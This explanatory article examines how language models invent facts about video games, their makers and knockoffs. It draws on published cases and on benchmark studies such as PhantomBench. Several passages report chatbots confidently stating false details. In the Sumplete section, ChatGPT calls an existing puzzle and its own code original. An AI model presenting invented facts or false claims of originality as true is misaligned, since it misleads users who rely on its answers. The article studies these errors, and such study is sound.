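# How language models invent facts by overgeneralising: the case of games, their makers and their copies

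## What does it mean for a language model to overgeneralise?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes some words, calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them all sorts of factual questions, including questions about video games. Many of the answers are right, but sometimes a model describes a game that nobody made, or credits a little-known game to the company behind a much better-known one.

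A language model overgeneralises when it applies a pattern learned from similar cases to a case where the pattern does not hold. The resulting errors tend to look plausible. An invented game has the rules that games of its sort usually have, and a company wrongly named as a game's maker is one that does make such games.

### How a text predictor comes to state facts

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pretraining, the model works through a very large collection of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random, so its first predictions are random too. After each prediction, the training procedure computes an error from p, the probability the model gave to the token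 that came next. The error is usually −ln p, which is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to give that token a higher probability next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the predictions good.

A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, because it cannot reliably predict what follows "The capital of France is" unless its weights somehow encode the answer. No step in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false.

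Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. If someone types in a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes the model answer instead. Developers first train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then usually train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and adjust the language model towards responses that score well. Most of the model's factual knowledge still comes from pretraining. An answer given without a web search or a supplied document is called closed-book. The model has no copy of its training text to look things up in, so it relies on its weights for the facts in such an answer.

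The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, gives an example of what happens when the weights do not contain the answer. A text breaks off after "I went out with my friend Mr." A surname must follow, but nothing shows which, so the best guess is Smith, the most common one. The model spreads its probability over thousands of surnames, and that spread may reflect the uncertainty fairly. The program then has to pick one token and print it, and later predictions build on that name as they would on any other word in the text. The same happens after "The game was developed by", and the studio's name looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 4% or 99%.

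### The quarrel over "hallucination"

The result is usually called hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no basis but that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, and adds that models produce such statements when uncertain instead of admitting the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues distinguish contradictions of known facts from fabrications. Naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone is a contradiction, as is naming the wrong maker for a real game. Fabrications include invented games and, in their example, the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists.

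Few people are happy with the word "hallucination". Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that in medicine it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A model answering a typed question has no sensory experience. A common alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that fill a gap without intent to deceive. Alexander prefers "guesses", because "hallucination" makes models seem mad when they are doing what pupils do in exams. A pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin can write "Thomas Edison", which is the right answer to perhaps one in ten such questions in American history, and lose nothing by guessing.

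His further claim, that training does not penalise wrong guesses, is imprecise about pretraining, because a model that put nearly all its probability on Edison would incur a large error whenever another name followed. But pretraining does not reward the model for leaving the space blank, since the training text nearly always has a name there.

Mike Caulfield, who writes about how to judge information online, complains instead that the word now covers every error a model makes. This is the objection that matters in practice for the study of invented games, because two similar false answers can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the other.

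### From "goed" to Aunt Esther

Small children learning English say "goed", although adults say "went". They have picked up the rule that the past tense takes "-ed" and applied it to an irregular verb. The same rule gives them the correct past tense of verbs they have only just met. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature, told them it was a "wug", and asked for the word for two of them. Most said "wugs", a word they had never heard.

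Language models also get a great deal right by generalising. A model asked about a football-management game that came out after its training ended can reply that the player picks the team and buys and sells footballers. It has no information about that game, but the reply is very probably correct. A model that could not generalise would be useless for any sentence that was not in its training text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose early research dealt with errors like "goed", writes in *Humans versus Machines*, "The very process that LLMs use to generalize also creates hallucinations." He adds that some errors would remain even if the training data were perfect.

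Marcus (2001) had already addressed a related problem in *The Algebraic Mind*, which devotes a chapter to the difference between kinds, such as cats, and individuals, such as Felix. He observes that people do not automatically extend what they know about one individual to another. Someone who hears that Aunt Esther won the lottery does not assume that Aunt Elaine won it too. This observation is about people, and his case against neural networks rests on separate arguments and a small experiment.

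The networks were multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which input units feed a middle layer that feeds output units. Each input unit typically stood for a property or a category, such as having four legs or being a cat. If two cats, Felix and Morris, had the same properties, they switched on the same units, and the network could not tell them apart. Marcus quotes Donald Norman's 1986 remark that such systems are very good at general properties and produce default values automatically, while "keeping individual instances separate seems much harder". A default value is what we assume when we lack specific information, such as that a dog we have never seen has four legs.

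Marcus based the experiment on a test that Cristina Sorrentino had given to three-year-olds. She showed them a stuffed bear in a bib and told them, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib, and put the bib on a second, identical bear in the first bear's old place. When she asked which one was Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear and would not call the second one Zavy. Marcus ran a multilayer perceptron on the same task, and its "Zavy" unit responded more strongly to the second bear. The network had linked the name to a set of properties that the second bear now had. One remedy he discusses is a system that creates a separate record for each individual, as a database does, and stores information about that individual in it.

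*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) still lists this distinction among three things that, on Marcus's view, any adequate cognitive architecture must support. It is less clear how much of his 2001 argument applies to language models. His test was about keeping track of a toy as it moved, not recalling facts. A language model also receives names as input, so "Felix" and "Morris" reach it as different inputs, and today's models do recall an enormous number of facts about individuals. The argument still supports the narrower point that a language model has no separate record for each game that is either there or missing. Everything it has learned about all games is stored in the same weights, and where those weights hold little about one game, the defaults from similar games can fill the gap.

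### Three sources of a false answer

Two invented games, F and G, help distinguish the possibilities. F is a famous puzzle game from studio A, and thousands of web pages discuss it. G is an obscure puzzle game from studio B that shares a title word with F, and only a handful of pages mention it. Someone asks a model who made G, and the model answers "studio A".

The model may have repeated a false claim from its training text. If a web page credited G to studio A, the model would have learned that claim the same way it learns true ones, so the error would be in the text rather than in how the model learned.

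It may also have guessed where no pattern exists, as with release dates. Knowing about other puzzle games doesn't help predict the day of the month on which G came out, so each day has roughly a 1 in 30 chance of being right, and any day the program prints will sound plausible.

Or it may have misapplied a pattern. Suppose the training text mentions 100 puzzle games with the title word that F and G share, and 90 of them are sequels and spin-offs of F made by studio A. A model that answers "studio A" for every such game will be right about those 90 and about next year's sequel, which it has never read about, but wrong about the other ten, including G. Its answer follows P(maker | genre, title word), which is 0.9 for studio A, when the question was about P(maker | G), which is 1 for studio B.

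Guesses and misapplied patterns shade into each other. "Smith" rests on a real pattern, only a very weak one, and Edison is somewhere in between. What varies is how sharply the similar cases point to a single answer. A copied falsehood, by contrast, differs in kind, because somebody wrote it down first. The three should therefore leave different traces:

| Test | Copied falsehood | Guess without a pattern | Misapplied pattern |
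| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the training text for "studio A made G" | The claim turns up | No such claim | No such claim, but many true ones about A and similar games |
| Ask the same question many times | Mostly the same answer | Answers scatter | Mostly the same answer |
| Change G's title to resemble a famous game from studio C | The error loses its support | Answers still scatter | The answer moves towards studio C |

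Searching the training text is the most direct test, but few outsiders can do it because most large developers keep that text private. Asking repeatedly is easy and exposes pure guesses, but it cannot separate a copied falsehood from a misapplied pattern, since the model answers consistently in both cases. Changing the title can separate them, but this test needs a control. The model may name a very large studio for all kinds of obscure games, much as it may name Edison for inventions, so the tester should also count how often it names studio A for games that do not resemble F at all. Some cases will still be mixed. For example, the person who wrote the false web page may have assumed from the title that G belonged to studio A, in which case the model has copied somebody else's overgeneralisation.

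An AI-written biography of the American actor Harry Shearer shows how hard it is to sort errors by cause without such tests. Marcus discusses it in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* and attributes it to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The biography called Shearer British. Marcus explains this as a misapplied pattern, since many entertainers, comedians and musicians are British, and so "British" often occurs near the words that also surround Shearer's name. The biography also renamed his character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap* from Derek Smalls to "David Stanhill", a name that neither Marcus nor Shearer could connect with anyone. That looks more like a guess that got only the form right. The biography also linked Shearer to *Jaws*, though he says he had nothing to do with it. This error could be any of the three kinds, especially since AI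 Overviews draws on web pages and might have found the claim on one. Marcus's account of "British" is persuasive, but he inferred it from the output and ran no test to rule out the alternatives.

### Why copies of games invite the error

A knockoff is a game made to resemble a more successful one. Real knockoffs are common and have a long history. In the United States they can be legal, because copyright covers a game's code, art and music but not its rules. In 1987, two years after Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros.*, the German publisher Rainbow Arts released *The Great Giana Sisters*, which copied even the title's pattern of a boastful adjective, an Italian first name and a pair of siblings. In 2014 Gabriele Cirulli put *2048* online for free, about a month after the puzzle game *Threes* went on sale. *2048* plays very much like *Threes* and soon became better known.

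Knockoff games are close to a worst case for a system that works from resemblance. Their makers deliberately copy the genre, the rules and often the words of the title, which are the features from which a model would generalise. The maker is the one attribute certain to differ, unless a company copies itself, as Sega did when it re-released *Phantasy Star* as *Phantasy Star Fukkokuban*. The rule "same title words, same maker" therefore holds for that game but fails for *The Great Giana Sisters*, and nothing in a title shows which case applies. The training text also contains few pages about knockoffs that could correct the pattern. The famous game appears far more often and can crowd out the rarer one, an effect researchers call knowledge overshadowing.

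Invented knockoffs are also believable because real ones are so common. For almost any hit game, it is nearly certain that somebody has copied it, but a copy with one particular title, studio and year is very unlikely to exist unless there is some record of it. A model that has read about hundreds of real copies can supply those details for a copy that never existed, and a reader who knows how common copies are has little reason to doubt them. A web search that finds nothing doesn't settle the matter, because many real knockoffs have left almost no trace either.

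## What have models invented about games, their makers and their copies?

People who catch a model inventing something about a game usually know the game already, or look for it afterwards and find nothing. They have published few cases, and some of these omit the exact question and answer. Nobody ran the tests that would show whether the model in each case had copied a falsehood, guessed or misapplied a pattern, so the causes suggested here are only the most likely ones.

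Models make five kinds of error. They describe a real game in terms that fit another game or the genre in general (a borrowed identity), or credit a real work to someone who did not make it (a wrong maker). They invent a knockoff (an invented copy), or a further work in a real series or by a real maker (an invented sequel). They also present something old as new (a false claim of originality).

### A reprint described as a remake

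The best-documented case concerns *Phantasy Star Fukkokuban*, a cartridge that Sega released in Japan in 1994 for its Mega Drive console (the Genesis in North America). "Fukkokuban" is Japanese for a reprint or facsimile edition. The cartridge holds the original *Phantasy Star*, a 1987 role-playing game for the Mega Drive's predecessor, the Master System. The cartridge's wiring switches the Mega Drive into Master System mode, so the game runs unchanged.

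In February 2026 the retro-gaming blogger behind Nicole Express searched for the release date of the Mega Drive cartridge of *Phantasy Star*. According to one of the top results, an article on the website Press Start Gaming, the game had updated graphics and sound, redesigned characters and enemies, weather effects and a day-night cycle. The game has no weather or day-night cycle. When the blogger compared the cartridge's title screen with that of her own Master System copy, she could tell them apart only because hers was the American release. The *Phantasy Star* entry on Sega Retro, a wiki about Sega's products, also describes the cartridge as the Master System version on a Mega Drive board.

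The blogger thought a machine had written the article. Nobody has confirmed this, but the article's first sentence was "Game data not found," which looks like an error message from a program that found no entry for the game in its database and produced an article anyway.

She then asked ChatGPT to describe the game from its internal data, without using the internet. It gave a different wrong answer, calling the game a retro compilation release of the original from the era of the Saturn, the console that followed the Mega Drive. Sega did release a *Phantasy Star Collection* for the Saturn in 1998, and the blogger thought the rest of ChatGPT's description was fairly close to that collection's version of the game.

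Her explanation is that a model has plenty of text about *Phantasy Star*, very little about this cartridge, and a word in the title that means "reprint", so it describes what a remake would plausibly be like. She adds that details of the real remake, *Phantasy Star Generation: 1* for the PlayStation 2, may have been mixed into the description. That remake did have new graphics and music, as the article claimed the cartridge did.

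Sega's other re-releases support her explanation. Sega Retro lists six later re-releases of the game besides the remake, and four of them changed something. For example, the Saturn version added a second Japanese script, and the Switch version draws maps of the dungeons automatically. Someone who knew only that the 1994 cartridge was a re-release would be right to expect changes, but the cartridge is an exception. A misapplied pattern therefore fits both errors better than a pure guess does. ChatGPT probably did not copy the web article, since the two disagree about what the game is. It was also partly right, since the cartridge is a re-release of the original and not a new entry in the series. But the blogger reports only one reply, so we don't know whether ChatGPT would have named the Saturn again.

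The factual record is also limited. Sega Retro lists a price of 4,800 yen for the cartridge, but also reports a general belief that Sega gave it away in a contest.

An earlier post on the same blog, *Spooky ghost stories*, covers *Mahjong Daireikai* ("Great Spirit World"), a 1989 arcade game developed by NMK and published by Jaleco. The only Japanese source the blogger could find was an article dated 7 January 2026. It describes eerie ghosts, spirits from Japanese folklore and a player who navigates the spirit world. The game is actually strip mahjong. Its ghost is a photographer who died seven pictures short of a thousand nudes, and the heroine helps him finish by beating six other women at mahjong. The blogger knows this because she owns the circuit board and has played the game.

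The article's headline correctly named NMK, but its description of the game seems to come from the game's title. She is almost certain that a language model wrote the article, because of its date and content. A poorly paid writer who had never seen the game could have made the same mistake, though she suspects that such a writer would at least have looked up a few facts. Reading the title literally gives the wrong answer for *Daireikai*, although it would have given the right one for *Fukkokuban*.

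### Rules and features that similar games have

A model can also identify a game correctly but fill in its rules from elsewhere. In *Hallucinations are not the same as errors* (2025), on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin says he asked an AI system about obsolete card games and received a 1,000-word essay on Lansquenet with invented rules, strategies and betting techniques. He doesn't name the system, quote the essay or explain how he checked it, so the case is weak evidence.

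Lansquenet is a real and very simple gambling game. In its usual form, the banker turns up one card for himself and one for the players, then keeps turning over cards until one matches either card in rank, which settles the bets. The players decide almost nothing except how much to stake, so there is little strategy to write about. This essay probably had a part on strategy because essays on card games normally do. The individual rules may have been guesses within that familiar outline.

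Al-Sibai, in *Google's AI Is Committing a Unique Evil*, relays a false tip about the game *Trash Goblin* that the games journalist Stephen Totilo reported in his newsletter, Game File. The player is a goblin who chips the dirt off trinkets and sells them. Totilo asked Google whether the chipping could damage a trinket. Google's AI Overview answered yes, and advised players to take care with the dirt directly attached to the trinket, because hitting it could break the trinket. In fact, nothing the player does can damage one.

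Chisels break things, and many games punish carelessness, so the answer would have been a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar game. The wording of the question may also have encouraged this answer, since players mostly ask about damage in games that have it. But Al-Sibai's article does not identify the web pages behind the answer, so the claim may have come from one of them.

The same thing happens with products. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, relays Adrian Holovaty's account of Soundslice, a service that scans sheet music. ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice could import guitar tablature typed in plain text, which it could not. Enough users tried this for the company to notice, so ChatGPT must have given the same false answer many times, which suggests that it was not a random guess. Soundslice then built the feature.

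### Further works by a real maker

Amit Patel runs Red Blob Games, a website of tutorials on game programming. In his server's error log, he found a request for a page on autotiles, map tiles that a program chooses to match their neighbours. He had never written such a page. According to the log, the visitor had followed a link in ChatGPT.

When Patel asked ChatGPT what Red Blob Games had on autotiles, it replied that it couldn't find any evidence of a page on them. He then asked about the site's tutorial on wave function collapse, a method of generating maps and patterns. ChatGPT described an in-depth, highly regarded guide and gave an address for it, but there is no such tutorial. Only the second question implied that the page existed, which may explain the difference, but the topics also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

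Patel found in the log several hundred more addresses that ChatGPT had given out for pages that did not exist. Six of them end in "voronoi-diagram" (a Voronoi diagram divides a surface into regions around a set of points) and differ only in a four-digit number: 1830, 1841, 1843, 1846, 1847 and 1848. On this part of Patel's site, the first two digits stand for the year, so all six addresses share a topic and a year, 2018, and only the last two digits vary. Patel could plausibly have written about most of the topics in the invented addresses, and he suspects that 2018 may have been his most productive year. A single invented address can therefore combine a misapplied pattern, in its topic and year, with a pure guess in its last two digits.

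Other addresses were close to those of real pages, such as the right file name in the wrong folder. The log records only errors, so it cannot show what share of ChatGPT's links to the site were wrong.

Red Blob Games now has a notice at one of the invented addresses saying that ChatGPT made the page up. The notice links to attempts at the missing page that Patel and a friend got from Claude and Gemini. Because the invented address now opens, checking only whether the link works won't reveal that ChatGPT made it up.

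In Tax Research UK's *Chat GPT a word of warning* (2025), a blogger describes a similar experience. He asked ChatGPT to find one of his old posts and list ten others on the same theme, with their addresses. Some of the titles didn't sound like his, so he checked three, and none existed. He had picked the ones that looked wrong, so we can't infer from them how many of the others were real.

Book series make the pattern easier to see, because the true list is short and public. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Please*, a post on his blog, describes asking a chatbot for the title of the second volume of Elisabeth Wheatley's "Daindreth" fantasy series. The chatbot named a title and added a list of all five volumes:

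| Volume | Chatbot's list | Actual series, according to DeLong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *Rise of the Sparrows* | *Daindreth's Assassin* |
| 2 | *Daindreth's Assassin* | *Daindreth's Outlaw* |
| 3 | *Daindreth's Outrider* | *Daindreth's Traitor* |
| 4 | *Daindreth's Traitor* | *Daindreth's Sorceress* |
| 5 | *Daindreth's Champion* | *Daindreth's Empress* |

DeLong's introduction says the chatbot's second volume, *Assassin*, doesn't exist, but his own list has it as the first. The chatbot's list looks like the real one moved down a place. It starts with *Rise of the Sparrows*, a real novel by another author, Sarina Langer, so *Assassin* is second and *Traitor* is fourth. *Outrider* and *Champion* replace *Outlaw* and *Sorceress*, and *Empress* is missing from the end. The answer therefore contains one wrong author and two invented sequels. The chatbot also described the plot, and DeLong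 dismisses that description as invented.

A model can produce a title that was not in its training text, such as *Daindreth's Outrider*. A few real titles that combine "Daindreth's" with a word for a person's role are enough of a pattern, and "Outrider" begins like the true title. DeLong cannot see where "Outrider" and "Champion" came from, because he pictures a chatbot as finding the closest conversation in its training text and continuing as the human writer did, and nobody would have been discussing *Daindreth's Outrider*. *Rise of the Sparrows* is harder to explain. The chatbot may have taken it from Langer, or it may have followed the common form "Rise of the ..." and matched her title by chance.

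The false sequel *Bugsnax 2* came from a fan's web page, not from a model overgeneralising. In September 2024 Google was telling people who searched for a sequel to the game *Bugsnax* that *Bugsnax 2 the City* would come out on 15 October, although the developer, Young Horses, was not making one. PC Gamer's *Google results insist a Bugsnax sequel is coming out next month* (2024) traced the claim to Idea Wiki, a site where fans post ideas for works that don't exist. Philip Tibitoski, the co-founder of Young Horses, blamed AI, but the text appeared in a featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google places above its search results. Google's system had wrongly chosen the fan's page and copied the title and release date from it. No such page is known for *Daindreth's Outrider*.

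### A new puzzle that was already on sale

On 3 March 2023 Daniel Tait (2023) published *Sumplete*, a puzzle that he believed ChatGPT had invented. He had asked it for games like Sudoku, but he already knew the ones it suggested, so he asked it to invent one. He liked its fourth attempt, in which the player deletes numbers from a grid until each row and column adds up to a given target. ChatGPT wrote a playable version in about 30 seconds and, after a few hours of improvements, supplied the name. Tait wrote that "ChatGPT thinks" the puzzle is original, and asked readers to tell him if they had played anything similar.

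ChatGPT claimed to have invented a puzzle game that already existed. Giovanni Colantonio, who reported the story in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT 'invented' a game that already exists, then plagiarized itself*, found *Summer*, a 2020 Android game with the same rules, within minutes. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Claimed It Invented a New Puzzle Game. The Truth Is Complicated* identified an earlier match, *Rullo*, from 2019. Gizmodo treats both as mobile versions of Kakuro, a much older number puzzle, but that overstates the resemblance, since Kakuro players write numbers into a grid and *Summer* players delete them.

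It is unclear whether ChatGPT copied *Summer* or *Rullo*. The rules are simple enough that several people, or a program trained on many puzzles, could arrive at them separately. Tait's prompt did not simply trigger one memorised game, because when a reporter repeated it for Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT takes on Wordle*, ChatGPT produced a different game, "Hexa-words", essentially Sudoku with the letters A to F.

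Colantonio typed only "Can you code a game called Sumplete?" and received code for Tait's game. According to ChatGPT, the code was original and followed the rules he had described, although he had described none. He wondered whether ChatGPT had kept the earlier code or found Tait's post. Neither is likely, because at that time ChatGPT could not search the web and its training text ended in 2021. The "sum" in the name, and the name's resemblance to "complete" or "delete", may have been enough to suggest the rules. If so, generalising from the title worked here, although it had failed for *Mahjong Daireikai*.

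ChatGPT was wrong to call the puzzle original, wherever its rules came from, because it had no way to look for earlier ones. People who present an invention usually call it new, so "original" was the likely word for ChatGPT to produce. Tait told Digital Trends that ChatGPT's confidence bothered him most, and that he would have preferred it to name *Summer* or *Rullo* as its inspiration, if that was true.

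### Copies that nobody made

Colantonio also asked ChatGPT for new games in the style of famous ones. For a platform game like *Super Mario*, it proposed *Galactic Adventures*, about a spaceman named Max who collects artefacts on various planets, with five themed worlds and a second playable character, Zoe. For a game like *The Last of Us*, it proposed *Aftermath*, with the same heroes as the original, a girl named Ellie who is immune to a virus and a grizzled veteran named Joel who protects her.

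Neither answer is a hallucination, because Colantonio had asked for an invention. But *Galactic Adventures* has a title, a hero and a list of features. A model would only have to add a studio and a year, and claim that the game exists, to turn it into a hallucinated knockoff.

First-hand records of a model making that claim in reply to a factual question are hard to find, as are records of a model crediting a real clone to the maker of the original. The closest is an unverified comment by a reader of Game File, who asked Google's Gemini for a game with four words in its title, each beginning with K. Gemini named *King K. Rool's Krazy Kartoon Kapers*, supposedly a well-known, unreleased Super Nintendo game, and gave three supporting links, all of them broken. King K. Rool is the villain of Nintendo's *Donkey Kong* games, which often use names with a K in place of a C. The title follows that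 pattern but doesn't meet the reader's request, since it has six words and one begins with R.

Games F and G, the famous puzzle game from studio A and the obscure one from studio B, can show what the missing cases would look like. A model that credits G to studio A has named the wrong maker. An invented copy is more likely when someone asks for five games that copied F and the model has read about only two. After listing those two, the model fills each of the other three places by combining a word from F's title with a word common in puzzle game titles, and supplies a small studio and a year soon after F's release.

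Each of these choices is reasonable, but together they probably don't describe a real game. Suppose 20 options for the second word, 50 studios and 5 years are equally plausible. They make 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 combinations. If ten of these are real copies of F, a combination picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being real. Someone who checked the parts of an invented combination separately would still find that the studio exists and the year makes sense.

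The lack of published cases is weak evidence that models rarely make these errors. Someone who asks for copies of F usually doesn't know them all, and if they can't find one, they will naturally conclude that it was obscure. DeLong, by contrast, had a definite list of five books to compare with the answer.

### Which cases people publish

Most of these reports were written because a model gave a wrong answer. People seldom publish right answers, but *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025) includes one. Gary Smith told several models that he wanted to discuss a new version of the game called "90-degree tic-tac-toe", and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek asked him for the rules instead of inventing them. The exchange probably would not have been published if it had ended there. Calling the game new was also a strong hint that the models could not know it, and they might have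 responded differently if Smith had simply asked them for the rules.

It is also often unclear which model gave the answer. Godin and DeLong do not name theirs, and "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models since Tait used it in 2023. When Totilo reported another failure, by the free version of ChatGPT, several Game File readers objected that paid versions do much better.

The person reporting an error can also be mistaken. One reader of Game File asked an AI system how many Metroids the player must defeat in *Metroid II* and got the answer 47. The number seemed wrong, so the reader checked a video of the game and found 39. The game's counter does start at 39, but eight more Metroids appear shortly before the final battle, which makes 47.

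## How often do models make up facts about obscure or non-existent works and products?

Researchers can't calculate a rate from the published cases, because that requires a fixed list of questions and a rule for marking the replies. A reply about a real game can be right, wrong or an abstention, such as "I don't know". If the game doesn't exist, any description of it is wrong, so researchers don't need an answer key and only have to check whether the model abstained. The main difficulty is finding realistic names that aren't already in use.

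### Sixty thousand names that belong to nothing

Jung and Gonen (2026) created the 62,411 made-up names in *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, most of them medical. The other 25,510 are names of particular things such as festivals, elections and battles, with a small category for creative works and places.

Their program invented terms by replacing half the words of a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". To invent names of particular things, the program counted which two- and three-word sequences recur within a category. Frequent sequences, such as "Battle for", are usually the part that many names share, while rarer words identify one member of the category. The program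 combined the two to make names like "Battle for Wagner". The invented title *Daindreth's Outrider* has the same structure.

The program then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and encyclopedias. It tried four ways of capitalising the name and discarded any name that appeared even once.

A name's absence from Dolma is good evidence, but not proof, that the thing does not exist, because the collection ends in 2023 and the search found only exact wordings. "Battle for Wagner", for example, resembles the name of a real event, as Union troops twice attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863. A model that describes those attacks has misread an odd phrase rather than invented a battle. Two people also rated a small sample of the names on a five-point scale. They found the names of invented festivals, battles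 and other things less specific than rare real ones (2.6 against 3.6), but the difference in plausibility was not statistically significant.

Jung and Gonen asked four types of question about each name: whether the thing exists, what it is, when it happened or appeared, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the replies. It counted a reply as an abstention if the tested model expressed doubt, pointed out a problem with the name, asked for context or discussed a similar real thing instead. All other replies counted as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of the total. Four people also labelled a sample of 120 replies, and Gemini's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's.

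### Questions that assume the thing exists

Six small open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, failed to abstain on an average of 16.2% of questions about whether a thing exists and 33.4% of questions about what it is. The averages for "when" and "where" questions were 22.0% and 28.7%. Gemma 3 12B raises all four averages because its overall rate was 73.3%, ten times the 7.3% of Llama 3.1 8B. Without Gemma, the other five models still failed more often on questions about what a thing is (22.8%) than on whether it exists (10.2%).

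Patel's two questions to ChatGPT about missing tutorials had suggested the same effect, but they were about different topics. Jung and Gonen asked all four types of question about the same names, so the names cannot explain the difference, which they attribute to the assumption built into the question. "What is X?" assumes that X exists, and a model that accepts this assumption will describe X. The form of the answer may also matter. "Does X exist?" calls for a yes or a no, and "no" is correct, whereas a model can answer "Where did X happen?" correctly only by rejecting the question. The study does not separate these explanations.

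The effect also varies widely between models. The table shows the percentage of replies in which each model failed to abstain when asked about a sample of 1,200 invented festivals, battles, works and other specific things. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
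| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that works through a problem in writing before it answers, shows the effect most strongly. It almost never accepted that an invented thing existed when asked whether it did, but it gave a location for four out of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest commercial model in the study, did no better on existence than on meaning here, but on technical terms its error rate rose from 2.8% for existence to 35.0% for meaning.

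Larger models did not consistently invent less. Llama 3 70B invented more than the smaller Llama 3 model, and in the Qwen 3 family the rates fell as model size increased to 14 billion weights, then rose at 32 billion. More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS, but that comparison is unreliable because, with reasoning set to medium, the model finished only 48% to 60% of its replies to what, when and where questions about these names, and Jung and Gonen left the unfinished ones out of the rate.

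The category closest to games, creative works and places, has 441 invented names, including "Rock The Great Crime" and "You Are My Heart Places". Gemma 3 12B described the invented work or place in 94.3% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 5.7%. The average for the six small models was about 29%, compared with 18% when the question was whether the thing existed. No question in this category was about who made a work, so these figures don't measure how often models name the wrong maker.

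### What abstentions hide

A reply can count as an abstention and still contain an invented fact. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Qwen 3 8B replied that no such crash seemed to be well documented, but added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017, which would need to be checked separately.

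They read 64 abstaining replies and found specific claims about related things in 23 of them. Eleven of those 23, or 17% of all 64, included information that was false or about things that do not exist. If the same share of Llama 3.1 8B's abstaining replies did so, about 23% of all its replies would contain something false, roughly three times its official rate. But 64 replies drawn from several models are too few to give a reliable figure for any one of them.

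A low hallucination rate can also come from abstaining too much. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a 0% hallucination rate on invented names but would be useless. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented names, but they also abstained comparatively often on common real ones. Some of their apparent reliability therefore comes from a general tendency to abstain, not an ability to tell real names from invented ones.

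### Rare things that do exist

Many people who ask about an obscure game are asking about one that exists, so Jung and Gonen repeated their questions with real names, some rare (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) and some common (at least 500). They measured how often the model abstained in each of 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question and two sets of names. Combinations with many abstentions on invented names also tended to have many on rare real names, with a correlation of 0.755 (1 would mean that the two rates rose and fell exactly in step). The correlation between abstentions on invented names and on common names was only 0.322.

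On this basis, they propose using invented names instead of rare ones in tests. This works for measuring how often models answer, but they did not check whether the answers about rare things were correct. A model that describes a rare festival may be describing it accurately. The correlation also doesn't mean that models abstain equally often on both kinds of name. A model could abstain much more often on invented names in every combination, and the correlation could still be high.

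When a model describes rare real games and invented ones at similar rates, a fluent description is almost no evidence that a knockoff is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a model describes 40% of the rare real games and 30% of the invented ones that people ask it about. Someone who thinks a title has a 50% chance of being real, and then gets a description of it, should raise that to only 57%, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3).

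Researchers had earlier studied rarity by asking models about real things and checking the answers. PopQA, which Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes questions about who wrote a book or directed a film, and uses Wikipedia page views to measure how well known the subject is. Jung and Gonen cite it, among other works, for what they call the well-established finding that models make up facts more often about things that are rarer in their training text.

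This finding predicts that a model would make more mistakes about the obscure game G than about the famous game F, but not whether it would name various wrong studios or repeat the same one. Page views are also an imperfect measure of what a model could have learned, because they reflect how many people read about a subject, not how much is written about it. A knockoff without a Wikipedia page has no page views.

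### Software that nobody published

Like games, software packages have names, makers, versions and features, and new ones often imitate established ones. Researchers can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a registry, a catalogue from which programmers download packages.

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests designed to trip up models that help with programming, and gave them to 17 open-weight models. Many requests named a plausible package or feature that does not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the replies, and its grades matched a human's on 94% of a sample of 138.

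Overall, 54% of the replies were hallucinations, defined in this study as replies containing something with no basis, such as code that uses a non-existent package. A reply still counted if it included a warning that the package might not exist but used it anyway. Jung and Gonen's judge would have counted a sufficiently clear warning as an abstention, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

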